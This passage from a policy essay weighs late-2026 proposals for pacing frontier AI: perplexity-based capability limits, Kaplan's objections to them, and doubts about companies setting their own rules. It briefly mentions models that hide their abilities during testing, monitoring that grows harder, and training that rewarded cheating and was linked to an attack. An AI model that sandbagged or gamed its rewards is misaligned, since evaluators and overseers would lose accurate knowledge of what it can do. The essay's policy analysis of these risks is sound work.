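The last problem is that a test can miss an ability the model has. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques that can greatly change the results, such as having a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a user who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). Models that hide their abilities make the problem worse. Open Philanthropy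 concluded that capability tests are "not on track" for the role if-then commitments give them.

### The proposals of late 2026

Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise suggests that companies could more easily keep such commitments if they made them together. Dario Amodei proposed roughly this in September 2026, when he called on the industry to slow down. His November essay added the speed limit on AI that improves itself.

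Enforcing a limit on the pace of AI development requires a way to measure that pace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These are close to what Amodei worries about, but outsiders can check them only with access to a company's internal records. Anthropic says it will give several outside organisations that access.

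On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal that labs agree on evolving limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Going beyond each limit should "require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", as quoted by Downes (2026) in *People must remain in control of the future*. The idea had a precursor in Altman's earlier call, with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, for an international body that could slow frontier development, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

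In principle, this puts the burden of persuasion on developers, who could not go past a limit if the evidence were inconclusive. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The burden would mean little without someone to judge the developers' evidence. Altman and Brockman do say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It might therefore have to come soon, because the UK AI Security Institute has found that monitoring is already getting harder.

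### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman suggest a common measure of capability, *perplexity*, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. It measures how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a vast amount of writing. The model gives a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. If it typically gives the correct one a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the *loss*. A lower score means a better model, so a capability limit would prohibit models that score below some number.

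A perplexity limit is precise, unlike "significantly help" or "entry-level researcher". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures to track. He also quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation. Miotti and Wasil's limit on computation has this weakness.

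Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's idea as an if-then commitment, in which labs would adopt common limits and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

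It ignores *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, so it leaves out much of what makes models capable. It is also easy to game, for example by deliberately leaving a model worse at predicting kinds of text that don't matter to the company's customers. And a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead.

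Kaplan's last point is the most worrying for safety. OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack partly on training that had rewarded cheating. A limit that encouraged more reward-based training could therefore make such behaviour more common, unless companies also corrected the rewards.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, two years under a fixed limit would bring about as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers directly, and says a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, because companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would put more effort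 into everything else.

A perplexity limit would therefore slow AI without showing when a model becomes dangerous. It would work better alongside direct tests for dangerous abilities. Safeguards would be required if a model crossed the limit or if the tests failed to rule out one of those abilities. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, already allows for other measurements.

### Companies that write their own tests

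Companies that propose standards may be trying to avoid stricter ones. Downes calls OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Critics in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) had said much the same about an earlier OpenAI policy paper. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought that paper was a real improvement and liked its ideas on auditing and incident reports. But he also pointed to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. Brockman, who helped write the November proposal, was the group's biggest donor.

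Each company also has an interest in which measure is chosen. A limit on perplexity would hurt the company that leads in pretraining more than one that is better at reinforcement learning. This is a reason not to let either company choose the measure, though Pachocki or Kaplan may still be right.

The best reply is that some of what the companies have done required sacrifice, and a company that only wanted to look responsible could have sacrificed less. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would show competitors where it stood. Altman and Brockman say that September's pause came "at a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has often criticised OpenAI since leaving it, thanked Pachocki for sharing more than Anthropic had.

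These costs are evidence that the companies are sincere, but a sincere company can still set its limits too high, especially when a rival is close behind. It can also be wrong to think it should write the rules, even if it is right that rules are needed. Outsiders don't have to judge anyone's motives if the commitment names a measurable trigger, a judge the company doesn't choose, and a penalty for ignoring the result. OpenAI's proposal includes a possible trigger but no judge or penalty.
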